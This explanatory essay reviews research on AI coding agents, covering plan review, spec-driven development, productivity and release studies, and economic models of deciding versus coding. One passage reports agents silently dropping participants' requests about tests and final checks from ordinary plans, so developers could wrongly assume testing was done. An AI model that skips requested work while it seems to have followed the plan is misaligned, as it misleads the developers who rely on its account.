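| Average time reviewing and revising the plan | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Rounds of revision that participants started | 21 | 21 |
| Separate questions, requests and comments | 54 | 83 |
| – about tests or other evidence | 6 | 20 |
| – about what the software should do | 7 | 15 |
| Participants' requests that the agent carried out, among those researchers could trace | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |
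| Average time to implement | 15.0 minutes | 21.7 minutes |
| Average cost to implement | $3.29 | $4.15 |

The times for reviewing and revising include the agent's work on the revisions. Participants asked for as many rounds of revision in the usual plan mode as with Waypoint, but they raised fewer points, and more of them were about how the plan was laid out. With Waypoint, they said more about how the feature should behave. For example, one participant asked for the trash to keep bookmarks for 30 days and show how many days were left.

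It's less clear that the software improved. Every implementation passed every test of the features' stated requirements, and so did 16 further runs in which the agent had no plan. The researchers had chosen the features for their clear requirements, so an agent could get the main behaviour right from the description alone. A request as vague as the one about invoices would be a better test of planning. The tests also missed some serious gaps. One agent working from an ordinary plan finished only the server's part of the job, left out the web and mobile changes, and still passed.

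Six of the seven requests that agents dropped from ordinary plans concerned tests, final checks or delivering the work in stages. This makes it risky for developers to read the plan and assume that the agent followed it, a shortcut that Dhanorkar and colleagues describe. A developer who did that with the invoices might believe that the agent had tested the largest account when it hadn't.

Waypoint also made participants more willing to let the agent proceed, with an average rating of 3.88 out of 5, compared with 3.38 for the usual plan mode. They did no better with Waypoint on a short quiz about the codebase and their own plan. With 16 participants and three quiz questions, the study was too small to detect a slight difference in understanding, but some of the extra confidence may simply have come from the plan looking more thorough.

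Even in the usual plan mode, reviewing and revising a plan took about half as long as the agent took to implement it. This is design discussion, but only between one person and an agent.

### Spec-driven development

Some teams keep the specification after the agent has finished, and treat it as the main thing they maintain. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (Díaz, Gayoso and colleagues, 2026) describes the specification as a contract between people and agents. The team stores it with a full history of its changes, and agents produce the code, tests and documentation from it. For instance, to let customers export invoices from several accounts at once, a developer would change the specification first and then have an agent update the code. Two tools for working this way, GitHub Spec Kit and Kiro, divide planning into a specification, a technical plan and a list of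 tasks. The developer reviews each document before the agent writes the next.

Díaz and colleagues argue that teams need a shared specification because vibe coding leaves no record of the reasons for their decisions. If a developer decided in a chat that cancelled invoices should appear in the export, a reviewer would see only code that includes them. A new colleague might take this for a bug and remove them. When several developers work like this at once, their parts of the program also become inconsistent in naming and structure. A shared specification lets everybody, including the agents, work from the same decisions.

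One objection to this preparation is that it brings back the older "waterfall" approach, in which teams wrote long requirements and design documents before any code, and sometimes learned only at the end that they had specified the wrong thing. Agile methods became popular partly as a reaction to this, and favour getting working software to users early. One developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study now goes through product requirements, a technical specification, a user experience design, an implementation plan and a task list before any code exists. That would be absurd for the invoice export, and no document would show the team what an accountant notices within a minute of opening the file.

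In its defence, an agent can now draft these documents and rebuild the feature quickly when they change. A team could write one page in the morning, show a customer a working export after lunch and then correct the page. Waterfall documents were slow to correct mainly because people had to redo the code by hand. But somebody still has to read what the agent drafts, and people who barely get through one page of a plan won't read five documents carefully. So the objection is strong against long chains of documents but fairly weak against a single page like the invoice specification.

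Nobody has properly tested which of these effects is larger. Díaz and colleagues relied mainly on practitioners' reports, talks, tools and early vision papers, and they know of no peer-reviewed study that has measured how spec-driven development affects a team. There is some evidence on plans, which are narrower than specifications. Felder and colleagues cite a study by Liu and others of 16,991 runs by programming agents, in which suitable plans helped the agents resolve more issues, but poor plans led to worse results than no plan. The agents also often departed from their plans. A long specification that nobody checked could therefore do more harm than a short prompt.

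### Who plans first

Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, studied planning on a much larger scale, using data from Cursor, a code editor that added an agent in November 2024. The study covered 86,665 developers at 1,000 organisations and analysed 77,024 of their messages, according to *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* in the newsletter Research-Driven Engineering Leadership.

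According to LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025), nearly two-thirds of developers' first messages asked the agent to write code. The rest included requests to explain an error, interpret existing code or draw up a plan. The chance that a developer sent a planning message before asking for code rose by 1.6 percentage points with each additional 6.6 years of work experience.

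The same difference in experience was associated with a 6% higher rate of accepting the agent's code. With autocomplete, less experienced workers accepted more. Overall, people who planned first also accepted more of what the agent wrote. Planning may have helped the agent produce what they wanted, or experienced developers may plan more and, separately, know which tasks an agent will handle well. They may also have accepted code they shouldn't have. Like Anthropic's transcripts, the messages leave out any planning people did before they turned to the agent.

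Sarkar also estimated the effect on output by comparing 24 organisations that were already using Cursor with eight that weren't. After the agent became the default way of generating code, weekly merged pull requests rose 39% in the first group relative to the second. The organisations didn't reverse significantly more changes in the following six months. However, Dhanorkar and colleagues report a 26% increase, and LeadDev mentions both 39% and "more than a quarter". These figures may come from different versions of the analysis. Either would be a large effect, but the comparison group had only eight organisations, so one or two unusual ones could change the estimate considerably.

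Cursor and Sarkar later studied 500 companies from July 2025 to March 2026, a period in which the models improved considerably. Melas-Kyriazi, in *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, reports that requests about architecture grew by 52%, while requests about the look of the interface grew by only 15%. The average user's messages of all kinds grew by 44%, so if Cursor measured both in the same way, architecture's share of messages rose only slightly. For example, a category that began at 10% of messages would have ended at about 10.6%.

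## How much more software is shipped when agents write the code?

Developers who start using coding agents write several times as much code as before and submit many more pull requests, but their releases increase much less. This difference matters because a team has more to discuss about design when it finishes more features, but not necessarily when it just writes more code. The most detailed evidence comes from Demirer and colleagues, who followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where people store code and work on it together.

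### From lines of code to releases

The researchers first had to determine when each developer began using AI. They had confidential records for GitHub Copilot from Microsoft, which owns GitHub. For other companies' tools, they looked for traces in public projects. For example, Claude Code reads its standing instructions from a file named CLAUDE.md, so they used the date a developer first added or changed such a file.

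They then matched each adopter with someone who had been about as active exactly one year earlier. Suppose a developer started using Claude Code in June 2025, after making about three commits a week that spring. The match would be someone who made about three commits a week in spring 2024 and submitted a pull request on the same date in June 2024. The researchers looked a year back because many developers who seemed not to use AI in 2025 may have been using it privately. They required the pull request because people often try a new tool at the start of a busy period, so the match had to be busy too.

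The main results compare output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption with each developer's own average beforehand, minus the same change for the match.

| Increase in | Autocomplete | Synchronous agents | All tools together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | about 1,630% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | about 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | about 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | about 150% |
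| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | about 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | about 30% |

The last column adds up estimates for different groups of people, those who adopted autocomplete in 2022 and those who adopted synchronous or asynchronous agents in 2025. The 30% for releases excludes asynchronous agents because they can't publish releases themselves.

These are averages of each developer's percentage change, so someone who rarely codes counts as much as a full-time professional. If one person goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but their combined commits rise by only 11%. This affects the results a good deal because the least active developers gained the most. With synchronous agents, commits rose by 217% in the least active quarter of developers and by 62% in the most active quarter.

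The 20% rise in releases also averages very different results. Releases rose by 29% among people who adopted Claude Code, but by only about 1% among users of Copilot's agent and hardly at all among users of Codex. Claude Code may have been the better tool, or it may have attracted more skilled developers, and the study can't separate these explanations.

Releases are also a rough measure of how much software reaches users. The researchers could include only developers who had published a release in the weeks before adoption, which excluded most of the sample. Releases vary in size, and a team that publishes monthly will make twelve a year however many features each contains. Some of the extra pull requests may therefore have reached users in bigger releases without raising the count.

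### Could busy developers explain the increase?

People who adopt a new tool may be about to write a lot of code anyway. To check this, Demirer and colleagues repeated the analysis for two products without AI: GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, and Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. Commits jumped after people adopted either product, but most of the increase soon faded. They found no long-run effect from GitHub Pro and a 23% long-run increase from Docker, some of which may be a real benefit. Even if all of that 23% came from busy periods, and synchronous agents had the same bias, most of the 109% increase found for those agents would remain.

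*From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) summarises three field experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, in which AI tools raised the number of completed tasks by 26%. This is reasonably close to the 36% increase in commits from autocomplete. There is no comparable experiment for agents, but the timing of the increase in commits is some evidence that agents caused it. Among early adopters of Claude Code, the effect on commits rose sharply after Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025. These developers had adopted the tool months earlier, so a busy period that began at adoption wouldn't explain the rise.

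The figures for lines of code are the least reliable. Agents tend to write longer code than people do for the same result, so a 741% increase in lines doesn't mean developers accomplished eight times as much. Commits and pull requests are better measures. Developers could inflate these too by splitting their work into smaller pieces, but the researchers found that the average commit didn't get smaller.

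### More apps, but no more use

Demirer and colleagues also looked at whether more software reached the public. Apple's App Store received 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. The number of new apps on Google Play had been falling for years but recovered from 42,000 in January 2025 to about 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

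People didn't use new apps any more than before. The researchers added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months, and the total stayed flat or fell in all three stores. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86% on Apple's store, and the share of new Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

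One explanation is that many of the extra apps weren't very good, because developers could now publish an app without the testing and revision that would make people want it. Another is that people have limited time to find and try apps, so more apps compete for the same attention. The data can't separate these explanations or show whether use will catch up, since an app might take a year to attract users.

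This evidence is a poor measure of software made for a small, known group. If the dental clinic's receptionist used an agent to build a tool for printing the day's appointments, the tool would never appear in an app store, but it could save the clinic an hour a week.

### Why extra code adds so little

Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which software passes through six layers: lines of code, files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases. Each layer after the first requires both the previous layer's output and additional effort, such as reviewing code, coordinating with others or making design decisions. If agents produce more code but nobody puts more effort into the later layers, only part of the gain passes from each layer to the next.

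How much gets through depends on two numbers. The first is the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily more code can make up for a shortage of that effort. If σ is 0, code and effort have to be combined in fixed proportions, so a second pull request is useless to a team that has time to review only one. If σ is above 1, enough code can make up for almost any shortage of review. The second, θ (theta), measures how strongly a layer's output responds to the layer below. If θ is 0.5, a 1% increase in the layer below raises the layer's output by about 0.5%.

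Suppose the output of one layer grows by a factor of A and everything else stays the same. The output of the next layer then grows by a factor of

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The researchers estimate σ at about 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. Suppose, for illustration, that θ is 0.5 and agents double the supply of pull requests. Then A is 2, A^ρ is 1/8, and the next layer's output is multiplied by (0.0625 + 0.5)^(−1/3) ≈ 1.21, an increase of about 21%.

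As A grows without limit, A^ρ shrinks to zero and the formula becomes (1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1)). In this example, that is 0.5^(−1/3), or about 1.26. An unlimited supply of pull requests would therefore raise output by only 26%, and simply doubling the supply already achieves most of that. The limit is very sensitive to σ:

| σ, with θ = 0.5 | Largest possible increase in output |
| --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 26% |
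| 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.75 | 700% |
| 1 or more | No limit |

The researchers estimate θ at about 0.75 rather than 0.5, which raises the limit for one layer to 59%. But a gain in lines of code has to pass through five more layers before it reaches a release. Applying the formula five times with their estimates shows that even unlimited lines of code would raise releases by only about 9%. Autocomplete more than tripled the code, which would be enough to get almost all of that increase.

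Synchronous agents raised releases more, by 20%. The researchers attribute this to agents helping with more than lines of code, since they work across several files by themselves and help the developer prepare commits and pull requests. In the model, help at a later layer increases releases more because fewer layers remain to shrink the gain. For example, an agent that reliably checked an invoice export feature for missing permissions could speed up the feature's release more than one that wrote the code in half the time.

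The estimate of σ is fairly weak evidence by itself. The researchers fitted both numbers to the autocomplete results alone, because autocomplete affects only the first layer, and they assumed the same values at every layer. They describe the model as highly stylised and the exercise as suggestive. The low value of σ depends heavily on the steep drop from 228% more lines to 51% more files. If some of those extra lines were padding, the true drop would be smaller and σ would be higher. The researchers think padding is unlikely with autocomplete, because the developer accepts or rejects every suggestion, but a busy developer might well accept a needlessly long one.

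### What the model and the data leave out

The formula holds people's effort in the later layers fixed, but a developer who spends less time typing code can spend more time on review, and a company can move people to testing. Output could then rise beyond the limit, because more effort would go into the later layers. According to Eastwood in *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer recommends that managers move resources to the later stages of development, such as merging, releasing and maintaining software.

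The model also begins with lines of code, so it has no separate layer for deciding what to build. The researchers say one could be added, in which AI proposes features or designs and a person chooses between them. But without data for such a layer, their results can't show how much of the bottleneck is a shortage of decisions and how much is a shortage of review or testing. More design discussion would help if the invoice export is waiting for someone in finance to explain the rule for deleted invoices, but not if it's waiting for a reviewer to have time.

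The researchers couldn't measure software quality directly, and they had GitHub activity only from public projects. Internal records of GitHub's asynchronous agent in November 2025 showed that public traces identified only 24% of its users. The data exclude software that companies keep for their own use. The people in the study adopted their agents by December 2025, so the results don't cover the agents available a year later.

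### Inside companies

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed private records from 718 companies between January 2021 and March 2026. The records came from Jellyfish, whose software tracks the work of engineering teams, and included data from code, calendars and the issue tracker Jira. The researchers compared companies that had adopted AI tools with others that adopted them later or not at all.

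After companies adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. The number of Jira issues that teams resolved didn't rise significantly, and neither did the number of larger projects they completed. An issue counts as resolved once the work is in use, so resolved issues are a better measure of finished software than GitHub releases. The results rule out an increase of more than 12% in resolved issues.

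The issues teams finished don't seem to have become bigger. Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long each issue would take an engineer, and the average didn't change. They attribute the small effect on output mainly to slower code review. There is also no clear sign that companies used the saved effort to cut staff. Overall employment stayed about the same, and the study rules out a fall of more than 2.9%. The estimate for engineers is much less precise and is consistent with a fall of up to 13.8%.

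This result limits how far design discussion could have grown in these companies. The team imagined earlier built five features in 150 hours and spent 30 of those hours discussing design. If it finished 12% more features and discussed each for as long as before, design discussion would rise to about 34 hours. To reach the 50 hours in the earlier example, the team had to build 8.3 features. Design discussion could still have grown more than this if people discussed each feature for longer, or spent time on features they never finished.

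More recent figures from individual companies mostly count merged changes. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, July 2026) covers tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft, where all three researchers work. Engineers who took up Claude Code or Copilot's command-line agent in early 2026 merged about 24% more pull requests than they would have otherwise, and the increase lasted throughout the four-month study. These engineers already had other Copilot tools, so the 24% is the gain from adding a command-line agent, not the whole effect of AI. The researchers stress that a merged pull request isn't the same as the value it delivers.

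Spotify reported a larger increase. According to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026), the growth in merged changes led the company to review its quality and reliability controls, including its testing and its ability to undo faulty changes. This is one company's account with no comparison group, so AI may not have caused all of the growth. Still, it suggests that the companies using agents most heavily could see much larger increases than Microsoft's 24%, at least in merged changes.

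### Timing developers with and without AI

Experiments can measure AI's effect on a single task more directly. In an early experiment, developers finished a small, self-contained JavaScript task 55.8% faster with an AI assistant. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR (2025) tested AI on real work in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 developers who had contributed to their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had high standards for new contributions.

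The developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing bugs and adding features. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They expected AI to cut the time by 24%. Instead, tasks took 19% longer when they could use it, and afterwards the developers still believed it had cut the time by 20%. The gap is a good reason to be wary of surveys that ask developers how much faster AI makes them.

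This result is now mainly of historical interest. The trial ended in June 2025, before agents became common, and fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before. The confidence interval was also wide, from 2% to 39% longer.

METR (2026) ran another trial from August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial, and 4% less for the 47 new recruits. Both confidence intervals included zero, so the trial doesn't firmly establish a speedup for either group.

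By then, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting anything that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI would help most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Timing the work also became difficult, because some developers did something else while an agent was running.

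METR concluded that the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much larger. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis, estimated a 6% speedup overall, but 12% on tasks where the developers had expected AI to save a lot of time. If tasks like these were the ones that developers held back, the overall estimate would be lower than the true speedup.

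Giving everyone the same tasks avoids this problem. In *From Assistants to Agents*, Appelt and Glauben (2026) had 24 developers work on an existing codebase as if they had just joined the project. With Copilot's agent, they finished in 61.7% less time than with Copilot's chat assistant, and they found the work much less demanding. Their code wasn't significantly more correct. They also shifted from actively collaborating to passively supervising, which could make them slower to notice a mistake.

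A fast first version can also leave the developer less prepared for the next change. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), an online experiment, found that agents made people's initial solutions more accurate but left them with a poorer understanding of the code. When they later had to extend it, the agent no longer gave them an advantage. At the office supplies company, a developer might deliver the invoice export in a morning but struggle a month later, when a customer wants it to include credit notes.

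### More changes, and more failures

DORA, a research programme that was part of Google when its 2025 and May 2026 reports came out, surveys software teams about how often and how quickly they deliver changes (throughput) and how often those changes cause problems (instability). *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report* (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025) describes a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals, which found that AI mostly amplifies a team's existing qualities, helping strong teams become more efficient. *DORA 2025* (Harvey, 2025) reports that AI improved throughput but often reduced stability.

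The throughput result reversed that of the previous year's survey, which had linked AI to slower delivery. Harvey, who led DORA at the time, told TechTarget that it was unsurprising for throughput to improve before instability fell, because teams are always under pressure to move faster. That may be right, but a survey can't show that AI caused either change or that the instability will pass.

DORA's next report, in May 2026, was about the financial return on AI. DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026) summarises it as finding that productivity dips for the first one to three months and then improves. According to a blog post, *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), the share of changes that fail rises from 5% to 6% in the report's model. The number of changes is rising too. A team that made 100 changes a month would have had five failures at the old rate, and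 would have about ten at the new rate if it now made 165 changes.

The blog also reports two more dramatic but less convincing figures, a 242% increase in incidents per pull request and a nearly 60% increase in monthly incidents. If both described the same teams over the same period, the number of pull requests must have fallen by more than half, which contradicts the rise in throughput. The two figures probably come from different groups or different ways of averaging, so neither is a reliable estimate of what a typical team should expect.

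Separate evidence suggests that agents make code harder to maintain. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) compared open-source projects that had adopted agents with similar projects that hadn't. Commits rose by 36% in projects with no sign of earlier AI tools, but by only 3%, within the margin of error, in projects that already used an AI code editor. A measure of how hard the code is to follow rose in both groups, by 35% and 43%.

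In the second group, this measure was already higher than expected two months before the projects adopted agents, so agents may not have caused all of the increase. If agents caused most of it, projects with AI editors got more complicated code with little lasting gain in speed. That code could take longer to change later, and a study lasting only a few months would not measure that delay.

### Why the studies disagree

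These studies measured different things and used different comparisons.

| Study | Compared with | Measure | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demirer and colleagues, synchronous agents | Similar developers a year earlier | Releases | 20% more |
| Chen and Stratton | Companies that adopted agents later or not at all | Issues and projects finished | No significant rise, and at most 12% |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Expected output with older AI tools | Merged pull requests | 24% more |
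| Becker and colleagues | Same developers without AI | Time per task | 19% longer |
| METR, second trial | Same developers without AI | Time per task | 18% and 4% shorter, both uncertain |
| Appelt and Glauben | A chat assistant | Time per task | 62% shorter |

Saving a lot of time on one task can raise total output only a little. Suppose tasks like those in Appelt and Glauben's experiment take up a third of a developer's week. Saving 62% of that time would free about a fifth of the week. If the developer spent the freed time on the same mix of work, output would rise by about 26%, or less if the extra work had to wait for somebody else.

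Code review is one reason why results are lower for companies than for individuals. When a developer submits twice as many pull requests, colleagues have to review them and may get less of their own work done. A study that follows only the developer would count the extra pull requests but miss any drop in colleagues' output. Chen and Stratton's company totals include both. They also include engineers who barely use the tools, which lowers the average further.

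The studies also differ in their developers and projects. METR's first trial recruited experts who knew their code well, so an agent could help them less than it could help a newcomer. Many of the GitHub developers in Demirer and colleagues' study made less than one commit a week before they adopted an agent, so one free weekend could double their output.

The dates of the studies also matter because the models improved so quickly. METR's first trial used models from early 2025, and the Microsoft study ran until April 2026. Neither covers the agents of late 2026, which could raise releases by much more than 20% if they also took over much of the review and testing. Under Demirer and colleagues' model, releases would hardly rise further if the agents mostly wrote more code.

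## Why would cheaper code make deciding a larger part of the work?

When agents do most of the coding, deciding becomes a larger share of people's remaining work, even if they spend no more time on it. They spend more time deciding only if they also build more software or take more care over each project. Faster coding gives them a reason to do both, but it also gives them a reason to decide less, because a team that can rebuild a feature in an afternoon often loses little by choosing wrongly the first time.

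### The arithmetic of one project

Suppose the office supplies company wants a button that reorders everything on an old invoice. One developer does all the work in 30 hours (the numbers here are invented): 8 deciding, 10 coding and 12 delivering. Deciding includes asking the sales team what should happen when a product has been discontinued, and choosing a technical approach (which Narayanan and Kapoor would count as executing). Delivering includes testing, review and release. The table shows how the numbers change when an agent cuts coding to one hour.

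| | Deciding | Coding | Delivering | Total | Deciding's share | Projects per 30 hours | Deciding per 30 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding by hand | 8 | 10 | 12 | 30 | 27% | 1 | 8 |
| Coding by agent | 8 | 1 | 12 | 21 | 38% | 1.43 | 11.4 |
| Coding by agent, with quick prototypes | 4 | 1 | 12 | 17 | 24% | 1.76 | 7.1 |

With the agent, the project takes 21 hours instead of 30. Deciding still takes 8 hours, so its share of the project rises from 27% to 38%. If the developer stops there, the time spent deciding doesn't change. If the developer goes straight on to similar projects, deciding takes up about 11.4 of every 30 hours worked, up from 8.

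The last row is the case where the developer also has the agent mock up the button and shows the mockup to the sales team, so they settle in one meeting what used to take several. The company finishes more projects than in either of the other cases, but deciding takes only about 7.1 hours in every 30, less than before the agent arrived.

Deciding takes a larger share of the project if its hours fall by a smaller percentage than the rest. Coding and delivering together fall from 22 hours to 13, or 59% of what they were, so deciding would have to fall from 8 hours to less than about 4.7 before its share went down. Prototypes would lower its share if they halved the time spent deciding, but not if they cut it by only a quarter. Slower testing and release would also lower its share.

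The line between deciding and coding is also less clear than the table suggests. The programmer who built the invoice export by hand discovered the questions about time zones and deleted invoices while coding. Suppose 2 of the 10 coding hours for the reorder button went on questions like these, and the developer now has to answer them before the agent starts. Deciding would then take 10 of the 23 hours. In a time survey, its share would rise from 27% to 43%, but some of that rise would be thinking that used to be counted as coding.

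### Demand for more software

Starting another project makes sense only if the company has one worth doing. Suppose it has ten feature requests each worth more than 30 hours of a developer's time, and three worth between 21 and 30. Before using agents, it builds the ten, which takes 300 hours, including 80 hours of deciding. Once agents cut the time per feature to 21 hours, it builds all thirteen. The total falls to 273 hours, but the time spent deciding rises to 104.

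Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, a post on Alex Imas's Substack, explains that if the elasticity is above 1, purchases rise enough that the firm needs more workers, even though each one produces more. If it is below 1, the firm needs fewer.

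The time spent deciding can grow even if elasticity is much lower than that. As long as each project still takes 8 hours to decide, any increase in the number of projects adds hours of deciding, even if total hours fall. But if prototypes halve the time spent deciding on each project, the number of projects has to double to keep the hours of deciding level. The next table shows what would happen to work that used to take 30 hours, 8 of them deciding, assuming the price of a feature falls in line with the hours it takes.

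| Elasticity of demand | Total hours, no prototypes | Hours of deciding, no prototypes | Hours of deciding, with prototypes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 21 | 8 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 9.6 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 30 | 11.4 | 7.1 |
| 2 | 43 | 16.3 | 12.5 |

With prototypes, deciding grows only if the elasticity is above about 1.2.

Narayanan and Kapoor think demand for software is highly elastic, unlike demand for food. People eat a fairly fixed amount, so machines greatly reduced the number of farm workers. But the amount of software has grown about a millionfold, and the number of programmers in the United States has gone from almost none around 1950 to millions. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more room for growth in software that companies use for their own work than in consumer apps.

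The recent evidence is less encouraging than that history of several decades. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study by Federal Reserve economists that found US employment of software engineers is still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. If AI had already made software much cheaper and demand were highly elastic, employment should have grown faster than that. The study doesn't count self-employed people, so it may miss some of the growth. It's also possible that prices haven't fallen much yet because review and testing are holding back the savings from coding.

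In *Code is cheap. Show me the talk* (2026), Kailash Nadh, a developer for about 25 years, describes a bottomless wish list of projects that took too much effort to try. Nadh now finishes in days or hours what used to take weeks or months, and spends the time saved on things like architecture, debate and tinkering. This is one enthusiastic developer's account, but it describes both more projects and more discussion.

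The additional projects will probably need less deciding than the old ones did. A company that builds only features worth more than 30 hours can reasonably spend 8 hours deciding on each. Nobody would spend 8 hours deciding how a tool should work if it is worth only 3 hours to its users. As more of these small tools become worth building, the average deciding time per project should fall, even if large projects take as long to decide on as before.

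Some of the saved time may not go to projects. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) describes leisure on the job as the most direct way workers benefit from the time AI saves. If a developer spends less time coding and takes a longer lunch, deciding becomes a larger share of their active work even though they spend no more hours on it.

### What better tools leave behind

In the table, deciding still takes 8 hours even when coding takes almost no time. *No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1986) makes the classic argument for that assumption. It distinguishes accidental complexity, which comes from programmers' tools, from essential complexity, which comes from the problem they are solving. For the reorder button, remembering the right database command is accidental, while deciding what to do about discontinued products is essential, because the company would face that question in any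 programming language.

Brooks used this distinction to set a limit on what better tools could achieve. Removing all accidental difficulties can't make programmers ten times as productive unless those difficulties take up at least nine-tenths of the effort. If coding takes 10 of the 30 hours, eliminating that time leaves 20, so a developer can finish at most 1.5 times as many projects. Brooks thought most of the easy gains had already happened. High-level programming languages had made programmers at least five times as productive by removing accidental difficulties, which left fewer for the next tool to remove.

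Coding isn't the same as accidental complexity, though. Brooks counted specifying, designing and testing a program's underlying concepts as the hard part, so all three layers include some essential work. Some of the work of deciding is accidental, too. A developer who spends an hour looking for the person who knows the rule about discontinued products would have saved that hour if the company had written the rule down.

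Recent papers on AI repeat much of Brooks's argument. *The Specification Paradox* (2026) argues that automation changes where developers' effort goes as well as how much effort developers need. *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering* (2026) lists work that remains, including understanding users' needs, negotiating trade-offs and keeping systems secure. Both start from Brooks's distinction, so they provide little independent evidence for it.

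In *Against essential and accidental complexity* (2020), the engineer Dan Luu argues that Brooks's limit is wrong. Brooks could count accidental difficulties only in projects that people attempted in 1986, and many other projects involved so much tedious work that nobody considered them. Luu also points out that progress continued. About a decade after Brooks wrote, Microsoft had 1,400 developers and 1,700 testers working on Windows 2000, but its tools for combining their work allowed at most about 100 changes on a good day. Better tools later removed that restriction. In one of Luu's own data analyses, essential complexity was at most 1% of the total, because nearly all the effort went into coping with the quirks of the tools.

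Luu's examples are good evidence against any fixed limit on productivity, but they don't show that deciding will become a smaller part of the work. If only 1% of a task is essential and an agent removes nine-tenths of everything else, the essential part grows to about 9% of what remains. Deciding would stay a small part of the work only if people kept moving on to projects with new technical difficulties, which is roughly what they did between 1986 and 2020.

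Narayanan and Kapoor apply a version of Brooks's argument to agents, dividing software work into deciding, executing and delivering. They argue that AI has already sped up most of the executing, so making it instant and perfect would change little more. Deciding and delivering are harder to speed up because a team still has to work out what its users need and take responsibility for what it ships. Both also require people to understand the code and the business. Developers gain some of this understanding by writing features by hand, so they have to set aside time for it when an agent writes the code.

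They cite as evidence the gap Demirer and colleagues found between growth in code and growth in releases. But slow delivery could explain that gap as easily as slow deciding could.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that delegating decisions to AI won't leave people with less to decide. Once an AI can make a particular decision well, every competitor can use it too, so companies look for an advantage in decisions that AI can't yet make. This explains why people's decisions could remain valuable, but those decisions wouldn't necessarily take as many hours. The most valuable decision about the reorder button might be whether to build it, and that could take ten minutes.

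### Moving effort to the tasks that remain

Instead of spending the 9 saved hours on other projects, the developer could spend them deciding more carefully how the reorder button should work and testing it more thoroughly. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) explains why this can be worthwhile. It builds on a 1993 model by the economist Michael Kremer, named after the rubber seals, or O-rings, that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. That one fault destroyed the whole shuttle, however good the other parts were.

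In Gans and Goldfarb's model, the qualities of all the tasks multiply, so a perfectly coded feature that solves the wrong problem is worth very little. A worker has a fixed number of hours, h, to spread over n tasks, and each hour spent on a task adds a fixed amount, a, to its quality. If a machine takes over k of the tasks and does each with quality θ (theta), the worker can divide the same hours among fewer tasks. Imas's post works through the result. Output rises if

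θ^k × (ah/(n − k))^(n − k) > (ah/n)^n.

Suppose there are three tasks (deciding, coding and delivering), the worker has 30 hours, and each hour spent on a task adds one unit to its quality. Output is the product of the three qualities. Without an agent, the worker spends 10 hours on each task, and output is 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000. If an agent codes as well as the worker did, the worker can spend 15 hours on each of the other two tasks, and output rises to 15 × 10 × 15 = 2,250. Output would still rise with a worse agent, as long as the quality of its code was above about 4.4, because the extra time for deciding and delivering would more than make up for the worse code.

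For the reorder button, a developer who kept the old balance would now spend 11.6 hours deciding and 17.4 hours delivering. The deciding time is close to the 11.4 hours that came from starting more projects, but it all goes into a single feature, so the company gets one better button instead of 1.43 ordinary ones.

The weak point is the assumption that doubling the time doubles the quality. The developer might learn in the first hour with the sales team that half the products on old invoices have been discontinued, but probably won't learn anything nearly as useful in the eleventh. Extra hours make the most sense for complicated projects, or for teams that used to rush their decisions to leave time for coding.

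Gans and Goldfarb also find that automating one task changes how much a company gains from automating the others. A company may therefore automate several tasks together, even if automating any one of them alone wouldn't be worthwhile. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) adds that the order of the tasks matters. For example, an agent that can code and test the button without stopping may save more time than one that has to wait for a person in between.

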